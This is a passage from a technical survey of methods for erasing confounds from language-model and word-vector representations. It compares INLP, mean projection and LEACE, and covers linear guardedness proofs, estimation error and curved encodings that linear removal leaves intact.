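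Quirke and Belrose suggest an explanation similar to the one for the skewed features. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so a different edit for each class gives each class its own recognisable limits. Their edit is more drastic than subtraction, which only shifts the values, so the size of the effect may not carry over to activations. They also tried a projection that ignores class labels and removes directions in which the classes vary differently. It lowered ConvNeXt's description length slightly, to 4.92. This decrease doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which limits the amount of information but not how easily a particular network can learn to use it.

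Activations are continuous, which makes leakage less likely than with yes-or-no features, but they can still have the two risk factors. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a number format with only 128 distinct values from 1 up to 2. Subtraction in a more precise format can produce values between these, much as it did with the rounded features, although those had only ten values in the same range. Some layers also apply ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Subtraction then changes each of those zeros to −B(Z − Z̄), from which a nonlinear probe could recover Z. Since a representation has thousands of activations, the probe can also combine many weak traces of Z.

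No published study appears to have run the shuffled-feature test on a language model's activations with a nonlinear probe. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) comes close. It predicts a language model's activations from static word vectors, which are the same in every context, and subtracts the predictions. It then repeats the removal with the vectors assigned to the wrong items. This control shows whether the effect of the removal depends on matching each item with its own vector. It cannot detect the leakage that Hamdan and colleagues found, because the mismatched vectors no longer have any relation to the target. Detecting that leakage requires shuffling the activations while keeping each confound value with its own target.

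## Projecting out the confound's linear directions

Projection removes a direction w of length 1 by replacing each representation X with X′ = X − (w·X)w. In matrix form, this is X′ = PX with P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Since w·X′ is zero for every input, a probe with weights w gives all inputs the same score. The vectors x for which w·x = 0 make up the nullspace of w, and P moves each representation to the nearest point in it.

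The hard part is choosing w. If w is the weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts the confound, deleting it makes that classifier useless, but a new classifier trained on the projected representations can often still predict the confound from other directions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded by repeating the deletion. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), takes as input the training representations, a confound category for each one, and a number of rounds n.

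1. Set P = I, so that nothing is deleted yet.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the category from the projected representations, PX.
3. Update P so that it also deletes the directions of this classifier's weights.
4. Go back to step 2, using the new P, until n rounds are complete.
5. Return P.

The paper gives two stopping rules. In the text, the procedure continues until no linear classifier can predict the confound better than a guess of the most common category, while the formal listing uses a fixed number of rounds, n. Running n rounds does not guarantee that the first rule is met, so a researcher who fixes n still has to check whether a newly trained classifier can predict the confound.

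With two categories, each classifier has one weight vector and each round deletes one direction. Scaling each vector to length 1 gives the final matrix

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ.

This formula requires the weight vectors to be perpendicular to one another. They are if training starts from zero weights, because gradient descent on a linear classifier only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. After the first round, every input is perpendicular to w₁, so every later weight vector is too. Rounding errors or a different starting point can leave the vectors not quite perpendicular, so the published code recomputes P from all the weight vectors in each round. With k categories, a classifier has k weight vectors, so a round can delete up to k directions.

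Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors with 300 entries each. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words without error. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

### When every linear classifier must fail

INLP trains linear classifiers to test whether they fail. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier has a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if all categories have the same mean representation. The means are equal exactly when every activation has zero covariance with every category's indicator, which is 1 for examples in the category and 0 for the rest.

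Training tries to minimise the loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions. The theorem covers convex losses, including the one used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if its value at an average of scores is never greater than the average of its values at those scores.

If all categories have the same mean μ, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A linear classifier's score is w·X + b, so its average score is w·μ + b in every category. Replacing each example's score with the average for its category cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Every example then has the same score, so the result is a constant guess whose loss is no higher than the original classifier's.

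The converse is easiest to see for logistic regression with two categories, where Z is 0 or 1 and a share p of the examples have Z = 1. The best constant guess has zero weights and gives every example the probability p. If we move the weights slightly away from zero in a direction v, the average loss changes at a rate equal to the average of (p − Z)(v·X), which is −v·Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, choosing v = Cov(X, Z) makes this rate negative, so the loss falls below that of the constant guess. A constant guess can therefore be the best linear classifier only if the covariance is zero. With more categories, the same argument applies to each indicator.

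The last step connects covariances to means. If category j contains a share pⱼ of the examples, and X has mean μⱼ in that category and μ overall, then the covariance between X and the category's indicator is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). Since pⱼ is above zero, the covariance is zero exactly when μⱼ = μ.

Ravfogel and colleagues defined linear guardedness by accuracy instead of loss. After subtraction, the comma feature meets the definition in *LEACE* but not theirs.

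### What a projection has to delete

Applying a matrix P to the representations also applies it to their covariance with the confound:

Cov(PX, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

A projection P therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when it maps every column of Cov(X, Z) to zero. For a confound with two values, EleutherAI show that Cov(X, Z) equals Var(Z) times δ, the difference between the two class means, so P must remove δ and need not remove anything else. With k categories, the differences between class means span at most k − 1 directions, so erasing a confound with 18 parts of speech requires removing at most 17 directions.

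INLP instead deletes the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector w, which rarely points along δ. EleutherAI proved that for any linear classifier that beats a constant guess, w must be less than 90° from δ but need not be close to it. Deleting w removes only the part of δ that lies along w. INLP reaches guardedness once δ lies in the span of the directions it has deleted.

The two directions differ because δ describes how the activations change with the confound, while a classifier's weights must also cancel whatever else affects the activations. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* describes the same problem in brain recordings, where a decoder can put substantial weight on a channel that is statistically independent of the signal. The channel may be useful only because it records noise that also contaminates other channels.

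A numerical example from *LEACE* shows the difference in two dimensions. The first activation is 1 for statements about geography and −1 for statements about language. Plausibility, Z, is 1 or −1, and the second activation is the sum of the first activation and Z. All four combinations of topic and plausibility are equally common.

| Statement | Z | X | Classifier direction deleted | Mean projection | LEACE |
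|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, plausible | 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Geography, implausible | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Language, plausible | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Language, implausible | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) for plausible statements and (0, −1) for implausible ones, so δ is (0, 2) and points along the second activation. But the second activation minus the first is exactly Z, so the best classifier has weights (−1, 1). Its weight on the first activation only cancels the topic.

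Deleting the classifier's direction leaves class means of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a new classifier can still classify three of the four kinds of statement correctly. A second round of INLP deletes the direction (1, 1), which leaves every representation at (0, 0) and removes the topic along with plausibility.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection deletes δ directly:

X′ = X − (δ·X)δ / (δ·δ).

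*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method as a replacement for INLP. In the example, the method sets the second activation to zero and keeps the first, which preserves the topic. For k categories, it deletes up to k − 1 directions.

Mean projection still removes more than it has to. Half of the second activation's variance comes from the topic, which is unrelated to plausibility. Because the first activation also encodes the topic, LEACE uses the first activation to restore that part of the second. LEACE turns (1, 2) into (1, 1), whereas mean projection gives (1, 0). The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

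LEACE has three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract the mean representation μ and multiply by M = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. Project. In these coordinates, delete the directions that covary with the confound, which are the columns of M Cov(X, Z).
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by the inverse of M and add μ back.

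Written as one formula,

X′ = X − M⁻¹QM(X − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of M Cov(X, Z). If some combination of activations never varies, M has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

Whitening makes the change as small as possible. Every activation is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and we can rotate these so that only some covary with the confound. We have to remove those, but we can leave the others unchanged. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, each one adds separately to the average squared change, so keeping all the others gives the minimum. *LEACE* proves that the same matrix is optimal even if some activations count more than others in measuring the change.

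For a confound with two values, the formula reduces to

X′ = X − [β·(X − μ) / (β·δ)] δ, where β = Σ⁻¹δ.

β points in the same direction as the weight vector of the least-squares regression that predicts Z from X. LEACE therefore moves a representation along δ, but by a distance that depends on the regression weights.

This also explains why LEACE's projection is oblique. Mean projection moves each representation along δ to the plane perpendicular to δ, so the projection is orthogonal. LEACE also moves each representation along δ, but to the plane where β·(X − μ) = 0. In the example, the points move vertically to the diagonal line where both activations are equal, so they do not meet it at a right angle.

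Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point on a given plane. But guardedness only determines which directions the projection must delete, which leaves the choice of plane open. The best plane is usually tilted to follow the correlations among the activations. SPLINCE, a later method, chooses the plane to preserve the representation's covariance with the target.

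An oblique projection can make representations longer, for example by mapping (1, 0) to (1, 1). *LEACE* reports that when its projection was applied at every layer of a language model, representations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. The paper fixes this by averaging LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection matrix that deletes the same directions. Any such average still deletes those directions, so it preserves guardedness.

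Mean projection and LEACE are interchangeable for a linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights. Both delete only δ, so after either one the probe can produce exactly the scores whose weights are orthogonal to δ. The best probe therefore makes the same predictions after either projection. The choice can matter for a penalised probe, for a difference-of-means probe, or when the rest of the network runs on the edited representation.

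### Comparing the three methods

| | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes | Classifier weights, up to k directions per round | Differences between class means, at most k − 1 directions | The same directions as mean projection |
| Guarantees, on the data used to fit it | Nothing after a fixed number of rounds | Linear guardedness | Linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change |
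| Requires | Training a classifier in every round | The class means | The class means and the activations' covariance matrix |

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested mean projection on GloVe's male-associated, female-associated and neutral words. It lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to about 34%, close to the chance level of one in three. INLP needed 12 rounds to get as low. To measure side effects, they checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

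After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human ratings of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained an average of 0.478 by following one mean projection with 34 random ones, and 0.447 with random projections alone. Most of the improvement that had seemed to favour INLP's extra rounds therefore came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender.

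The difference is larger for confounds with many categories. *LEACE* reports an experiment on removing 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label.

*LEACE* also tested how much the smaller change helps preserve a language model's ability to predict text, by erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method that is equivalent to mean projection when the confound has two values. SAL's loss was worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only how common each token is, so SAL had destroyed much more than part of speech. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Editing only one layer before training a probe on it should do far less damage,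 since this experiment edited every layer.

Mean projection and LEACE are both sensitive to outliers. A few extreme examples can pull a class mean away from most of its class. Equalising the means may then leave most of the two classes apart, so a linear classifier can still be highly accurate even though none can achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a version that uses a multidimensional median instead, but computing that median exactly is too slow in hundreds of dimensions.

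As with subtraction, the guarantees hold only for the data used to fit the projection, because new examples have slightly different class means. This is a particular concern for LEACE when there are more activations than examples, as in Di Cicco's study of coding tasks. The regression inside LEACE can then usually predict Z perfectly on the training examples, which makes LEACE identical to subtraction on those examples. On new examples the prediction is only approximate, so LEACE changes the training and test representations in slightly different ways. Whichever method they use, researchers need to test on held-out data whether a linear model can still predict the confound.

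A confound can also be guarded across a whole dataset but still predictable within one class of the target, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on a single class in some experiments.

### The length control in a study of source evaluation

The distinction between δ and a predictor's weights matters for *Trust, but Don't Verify*, which projected out length from the representations of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open language model. The model read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions one source described a sound method, and in others it used technical jargon that did not suit the task. The researchers trained a difference-of-means probe at layer 8 to tell these versions apart in one of three subject areas (venture capital, marketing and public health) and tested it in another.

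Prompts with specious methods were shorter in all three areas, by an average of 5 tokens in venture capital, 26 in marketing and 41 in public health. The researchers ran a linear regression that predicted length from the activations, then deleted the direction of its weight vector, β. This lowered the probe's average AUROC across areas from 0.92 to 0.79. For a numerical confound, however, the direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and length, c = Cov(X, Z). In an ordinary least-squares regression, c equals Σβ, so it points the same way as β only in special cases, such as when all activations are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Activations in language models are strongly correlated, so the theorem does not guarantee that deleting β prevents even a linear regression on the same data from predicting length. The paper reports no test of whether length was still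 predictable afterwards.

The remaining 0.79 may therefore partly reflect length information. The drop of 0.13 also doesn't reliably measure how much the original probe used length, because β can put weight on activations unrelated to length, and deleting β can remove other useful information. Fitting the projection to c instead would be no harder, since it takes only one covariance per activation.

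The results for separate subject areas are more informative than the average:

| Tested on | Length alone | Residualised probe, trained on each of the other two areas |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 0.49 | 0.91 and 0.73 |
| Marketing | 0.85 | 0.80 and 0.79 |
| Public health | 0.94 | 0.77 and 0.72 |

In marketing and public health, length alone did better than the residualised probe. Length was tested within each area, but a rule that shorter prompts are specious should carry over between areas, since the relationship runs in the same direction in all three. Leftover length information could therefore explain the probe's success in marketing and public health. It can hardly explain the results in venture capital, where length alone was no better than chance, so these results are the best evidence that the probe uses information other than length.

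The same paper ran a similar control for jargon density, the share of words from a list of 39 technical terms. This was a stronger test because specious claims had more jargon than sound ones in venture capital and marketing but less in public health. A classifier that used only density had an average AUROC of 0.33 across areas, since the rule it learned in one area was often backwards in another, so the original probe's 0.92 could not have come from density alone. With the density direction projected out, the probe still averaged 0.89.

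## Confounds that seem to span many directions

INLP took 35 rounds to hide gender in the GloVe word vectors, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to hide it in BERT's representations of short biographies. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Yet for a confound with two values, removing the single direction between the class means is always enough for linear guardedness. Both can be true because the number of rounds also depends on factors other than how the network encodes the confound.

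### Why one classifier's direction is not enough

Suppose Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, N is independent noise from a standard normal distribution, and a network has two activations, X = (Z + N, N). The second activation contains no information about Z, but subtracting it from the first cancels the noise and leaves Z. The best linear classifier therefore has weights (1, −1) and never makes a mistake.

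INLP deletes this direction. The rest of each representation lies along the perpendicular direction, (1, 1), and is proportional to the sum of the two activations, Z + 2N. A new classifier can predict that Z is 1 whenever this sum is positive. When Z is 1, the prediction is right if N is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same when Z is −1. A second round then deletes (1, 1), which removes all that is left of both Z and N.

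The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Deleting the direction between them sets the first activation to zero and leaves only the noise, (0, N). Since N is independent of Z, no classifier can recover Z from what remains. If N were something useful, such as the target, whether it survived would depend on which direction was deleted.

In the gender experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male-associated or female-associated by how far each vector lies along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The label depends on one direction by construction. Deleting that direction leaves others that correlate with it, just as deleting (1, −1) leaves Z + 2N, and INLP then removes them one by one.

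The type of classifier also affects which direction INLP deletes. INLP often uses a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that when the classes are separable, the examples at their outer edges determine the classifier's weights. Moving examples within the interior of a class therefore changes the class mean without changing the direction that INLP deletes.

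### Changing the count without changing the information

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem based on this kind of example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Their representation is (S + *a*N, N), where S and N are independent standard normal variables and the label is the sign of S. Subtracting *a* times the second activation from the first recovers S for any *a*. All versions therefore contain the same information and allow the same linear predictions, and one deletion is enough to remove the label from each. But repeated deletion with a least-squares classifier takes one round if *a* is 0 and two rounds for any other value.

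In the proof, the covariance between the activations and the label always points along (1, 0), while the classifier's weights point along (1, −a). These directions match only when a is 0. Otherwise, some linear information about the label remains after the first round, although it may be very little. The best linear predictor can then explain 13% of the label's variance if a is 1, but only 0.6% if a is 0.1. In the second case, a researcher who stops when accuracy is close to chance might stop after one round.

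The count can be much further off with more activations. In one simulation, there were eight activations and a concept that needed two deletions. Removing one direction at a time took two steps when the activations were uncorrelated, but it took eight steps, which removed every direction, after each of 200 random changes of coordinates that mixed and stretched the activations.

A study of video models counted successive probes and took the large count as a sign that the models spread a physical variable over tens of directions. Jin and colleagues, responding partly to that study, applied its procedure to a simulated angle, encoded as a sine and a cosine, in a representation with four activations. Each round removed two directions. With independent noise, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. When they added the noise to the sine and cosine, it averaged 5.75 rounds, even with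 a cap of eight. At two directions per round, that is more than 11 directions in a space that has only four, because later rounds partly repeated earlier ones.

One test used a real video model, V-JEPA2, and a probe for whether a hand in a photograph is touching an object. The probe's AUROC was 0.822 before any deletion, both in the original coordinates and after an invertible stretch. After ten deletions, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 over five stretched versions.

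Rotating the activations doesn't change the count, but stretching them does. Whitening first, as LEACE does, removes this dependence, because a least-squares classifier's weights then point along the difference between the class means, so the first round deletes the right direction. Jin and colleagues caution that whitening is still a choice of geometry, and that there is no special reason to think it reveals how a network organises a concept. Their result shows that 300 rounds of removal are not evidence of 300 gender directions in BERT, but it does not show that there is only one.

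### Confounds that do need several directions

Removing a confound with k classes can require deleting up to k − 1 directions. If the mean representations for texts about geography, language and history form a triangle, equalising them takes two deletions. But the means for short, medium and long prompts may lie on a straight line, in which case one deletion is enough. The seven days of the week could need six deletions, or only two if their means lie on a circle.

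Deleting one direction stops a linear regression from predicting the value of a numerical confound. If the network encodes the number along a curve, however, removing the encoding requires deleting more directions. Removing an angle encoded as a sine and a cosine requires deleting two, and a more complicated curve can require many.

A researcher may also want to hide the confound separately within each class of the target. For the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted one gender direction for each of 28 occupations. They then measured how much more often a classifier recognised people's occupations for one gender than for the other. With BERT, the 28 directions reduced this gap by 52%, while INLP's 300 classifiers reduced it by 64%, at a similar accuracy. With averaged word vectors, the 28 directions did slightly better than INLP. Extra rounds can therefore help when the goal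 is more than equal means over the whole dataset.

### One-shot and iterative removal compared

Ravfogel and colleagues supported their claim about gender with a comparison on GloVe word vectors. After they deleted ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", a linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, accuracy was 54.4%. They inferred that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got accuracy down to 50.6% by deleting a single direction, the difference between the two class means. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach the same accuracy. The hand-picked directions were poor choices, and one better-chosen direction was enough to improve on them.

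The harm from the extra rounds is clearest in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025). Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations and checks whether the model gets worse at its usual task. If it does, the model may have been using the property. As a control, researchers delete the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed three grammatical properties from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so 94.1% of the time.

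| | Grammatical relation (41 classes) | Detailed part of speech (45) | Broad part of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy after as many random deletions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Directions removed by mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Accuracy after mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
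| Accuracy after LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |

For the first two properties, deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy more than INLP did, so the collapse after INLP doesn't show whether BERT uses grammar. Mean projection and LEACE remove fewer directions, and deleting that many at random left accuracy at about 94%, so the drops after those two methods do reflect the property removed.

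The 779 directions also cannot all be separate, because BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the words that BERT had to predict, INLP nominally removed 900 directions but reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 440.

The one-shot methods left slightly more information about some properties than INLP did. A new classifier identified grammatical relations with 14.3% accuracy after either one-shot method and 9.7% after INLP, while always guessing the most common relation would score 11.4%. INLP left the most information about broad parts of speech. These differences are small compared with the damage shown in the table. A researcher who deleted hundreds of directions before training a target probe could easily destroy the target information too, then wrongly attribute the probe's poor accuracy to the loss of the confound.

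INLP can also remove too little. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They tried to erase correctness with INLP and with RLACE, which trains a projection and a classifier against each other to find the deletion that hurts the classifier most. RLACE deleted a single direction.

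| Model | AUROC before removal | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The RLACE column doesn't show that these models store correctness along one direction, either. Cho and colleagues note that deleting one direction is enough for any concept with two values, however many dimensions the network uses to compute it.

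They also measured dimension by restricting the probe to the few directions that vary most closely with correctness. In all 11 models, probes did best with two to eight directions. This count has the same weakness as the number of rounds. For X = (Z + N, N), the first direction would be (1, 0), which predicts Z with 84% accuracy, and adding the second would raise accuracy to 100%. The method would report two dimensions for a confound that deleting one direction removes, because the second dimension helps cancel noise.

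### What estimation error leaves behind

Even the right method removes a slightly wrong direction, because it estimates the class means from limited examples. When the representation has many dimensions and there are few examples, most of the confound can remain in new data.

Suppose a representation has 2,500 activations and the training set has 400 examples, half with the confound and half without. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the activations have been rescaled and mixed so that within each group they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and that the true difference between the group means has a squared length of 4. If the activations are normally distributed, the best linear classifier for the confound has an AUROC of 0.92.

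1. Each group's mean comes from 200 examples, so its error in each activation has a variance of 1/200. The error in the difference between the two means has a variance of 1/100.
2. Over 2,500 activations, the squared errors add up to about 25.
3. The estimated difference therefore has a squared length of about 4 + 25 = 29, and most of it is error.
4. Deleting this direction removes only about 4/29, or 14%, of the true squared difference. The other 86% remains.

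The best linear classifier would still have an AUROC of 0.91 on new data, so the deletion has achieved almost nothing, even though it looks perfect on the training data.

In general, the share of the squared difference that remains is about d / (d + κ), where d is the number of activations and κ is n × p(1 − p) × D². In κ, n is the number of training examples, p is the fraction of those examples with the confound, and D² is the squared length of the true difference. In the example, κ is 400 × 0.25 × 4 = 400. Halving the squared difference would take 2,500 examples, and cutting it to a tenth would take 22,500.

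Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, derived the exact version of this formula and showed that it applies equally to mean projection and LEACE. They also proved that no other way of using the same data to choose one direction to delete can guarantee a smaller average remainder. Deleting more directions hardly helps, because each deletion after the first removes only 1/(d − 1) of what is left. In the example, 30 more rounds would remove about 1% of the remainder. A researcher who keeps running INLP until a classifier fails on held-out data may therefore delete many directions in response to estimation error, which again raises the number of directions the confound seems to span.

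Finding a confound takes far less data than removing it. With 256 activations and κ at 128, a statistical test would detect the difference between the groups 99.9% of the time, but the best single deletion would leave about two thirds of that difference.

When there are enough examples for the true difference to stand out clearly from the error, the remainder no longer depends on how strong the confound was. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate the remaining squared difference in this case as (d − 1) / (n × p(1 − p)). With 2,500 activations and 40,000 balanced examples, this is 0.25, enough for an AUROC of up to 0.64. (With 400 examples the formula gives 25, more than the original 4, so it does not apply.)

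These AUROCs are upper limits, since they assume a classifier that matches the remaining difference exactly, and a real classifier has to learn that difference from data. Jin and colleagues simulated this with 1,024 activations, only one of which determined the label. They estimated the mean difference from one set of examples, deleted it, trained a new classifier on 2,000 other examples and tested it on a further 2,000.

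| Examples used to fit the removal | AUROC of a new classifier |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

V-JEPA2's activations show the same pattern. After a version of LEACE removed hand contact, a new classifier detected contact with an AUROC of 0.876 when the removal was fitted on 100 images and 0.647 when it was fitted on 6,000. Estimation error alone could produce the remaining signal, so it need not mean that the activations contain a second encoding of contact.

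Subtraction instead shifts the two groups by the whole estimated difference, so in new data their means differ by the estimation error. In the worked example, the squared distance between the means is 25 after the subtraction, compared with 4 before. A linear classifier trained on enough new residualised examples could therefore predict the confound better than one trained on the original activations. A classifier trained on the examples used for the regression would not learn to do this, because the group means are equal in those examples.

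Pairs of examples can reduce the error. If each prompt has a short and a long version, subtracting one representation from the other cancels most of the content and leaves mainly the effect of length. The pairs should also be varied. Aimoldin and colleagues studied brain recordings from 100 people who slept wearing two recording devices at once, and tried to remove the difference between the devices. With 128 segments from a single sleeper, about 0.7 of the difference remained in new people, and only adding more sleepers kept reducing it. By the same logic, a thousand prompts from three templates may work little better than one prompt from each template.

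Checking whether any of the confound remains requires three separate sets of examples: one to fit the removal, one to train a new classifier for the confound, and one to test that classifier. If the first two sets are the same, logistic regression learns weights of zero and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on any test set, however much of the confound remains there. Scores close to 0.5, like those after RLACE, are therefore convincing only if the classifier was trained on examples that were not used to fit the removal.

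## Nonlinear encodings that survive linear removal

Even when a removal is estimated perfectly and a newly trained linear classifier scores exactly 0.5 on new examples, a small neural network may still predict the confound without error. Making the class means equal rules out only linear prediction of the confound, and the classes can still differ in many other ways.

### Equal means, different classes

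Suppose Z is 1 for plausible statements and −1 for implausible ones, and s is 1 for plain statements and −1 for those containing "not". All four combinations are equally common, so s carries no information about Z. A network has two activations, X = (s, sZ).

| Statement | Z | X = (s, sZ) | Product of the two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, plausible | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Plain, implausible | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
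| Negated, plausible | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Negated, implausible | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), but the product of the two activations is s²Z, which always equals Z. A neural network with four hidden units can recover Z by computing |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is 2 for plausible statements and −2 for implausible ones.

A linear probe with weights (a, b) gives the plausible statements scores of a + b and −(a + b), and the implausible ones a − b and −(a − b). Each class's scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. As with the comma feature, accuracy can still be above chance. For example, with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1, the probe gets three of the four kinds of statement right.

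Linear removal doesn't change this representation. Its covariance with Z is zero, so the slopes in subtraction are zero, LEACE and mean projection have no direction to delete, and a logistic regression in INLP's first round learns weights of zero. This zero covariance depends on the mixture of statements. Among plain statements alone, the second activation equals Z, so a linear probe can predict Z perfectly.

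The classes can also differ in spread. Suppose an activation averages zero in both classes and follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for implausible statements and 3 for plausible ones. The best rule calls a statement plausible if the activation is more than about 1.57 from zero in either direction, and it is right 74% of the time. With ten independent activations like this one, a classifier that sums their squares is right 99% of the time. Linear removal cannot detect the difference because it uses only means and covariances with Z.

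A network may encode a numerical confound along a curve. Suppose prompt length is spread evenly over some range, and the network represents it as a position on a circle, X = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees as prompts go from shortest to longest. Length has zero covariance with the cosine, so projecting out the direction that covaries with length deletes only the sine. The remaining cosine is 1 for the shortest and longest prompts and −1 for medium ones. A linear regression on the cosine can't predict length, but the exact distance of a prompt from medium length can still be computed from it.

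In the circle example, a linear function of the activations can recover a nonlinear function of the confound, so an ordinary linear probe can tell medium-length prompts from the rest. A researcher can deal with this by sorting prompts into length bands and treating the bands as categories. LEACE then equalises the means of all the bands, which deletes both directions of the circle, provided the bands are narrow enough. Banding does not help with the sign or spread encoding, where recovering Z takes a nonlinear function of the activations.

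### Curved encodings in language models

Language models encode at least some lengths along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. A linear probe on the representation after the first layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count is encoded along a curve.

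Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the second-layer representations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. Deleting the main directions of the curve damaged the model's predictions mostly where the next token was a line break, so the model uses them. They suggest that a curve is a compromise, because a separate direction for every count would take too many dimensions and a single direction would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

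Projecting out the direction that covaries with the count would remove one of the six and leave the other five. They did not test how well a classifier could read the count afterwards, but the circle shows what is possible, and the curves in some open models come close to that shape. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on seven models, using 150-character lines. The R² of the best linear probes ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B, and in every model except GPT-2, three directions captured at least 94% of the variance among the averages. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the curve traced a loop in its two main directions that closed after about 154 characters, so a full line went around about once.

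Dates show a similar pattern. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a probe that searches for smooth functions of a known quantity that a linear function of the activations can predict. Each new function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B's representations of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most readable function was almost the release year itself, and the top five together roughly separated the decades. Subtracting what the year predicts would barely affect the other functions, since they are uncorrelated with the first. The method could therefore help a researcher decide which functions of a confound to remove, although it may need tens of thousands of examples.

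Output length is another likely confound, because harder questions tend to get longer answers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's answer from its representations at the end of the prompt. On ordinary questions, the probes' average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median and about 51 for a regression on the prompt's length and wording.

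Linear removal would therefore remove some information about output length, but it is unclear how much would remain, because Merzouk and colleagues used only linear probes, which cannot distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. The character count was far easier to read linearly than output length, yet it still lay on a curve in six dimensions, so a high linear score before removal does not indicate that linear removal will be enough.

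### What nonlinear classifiers recover

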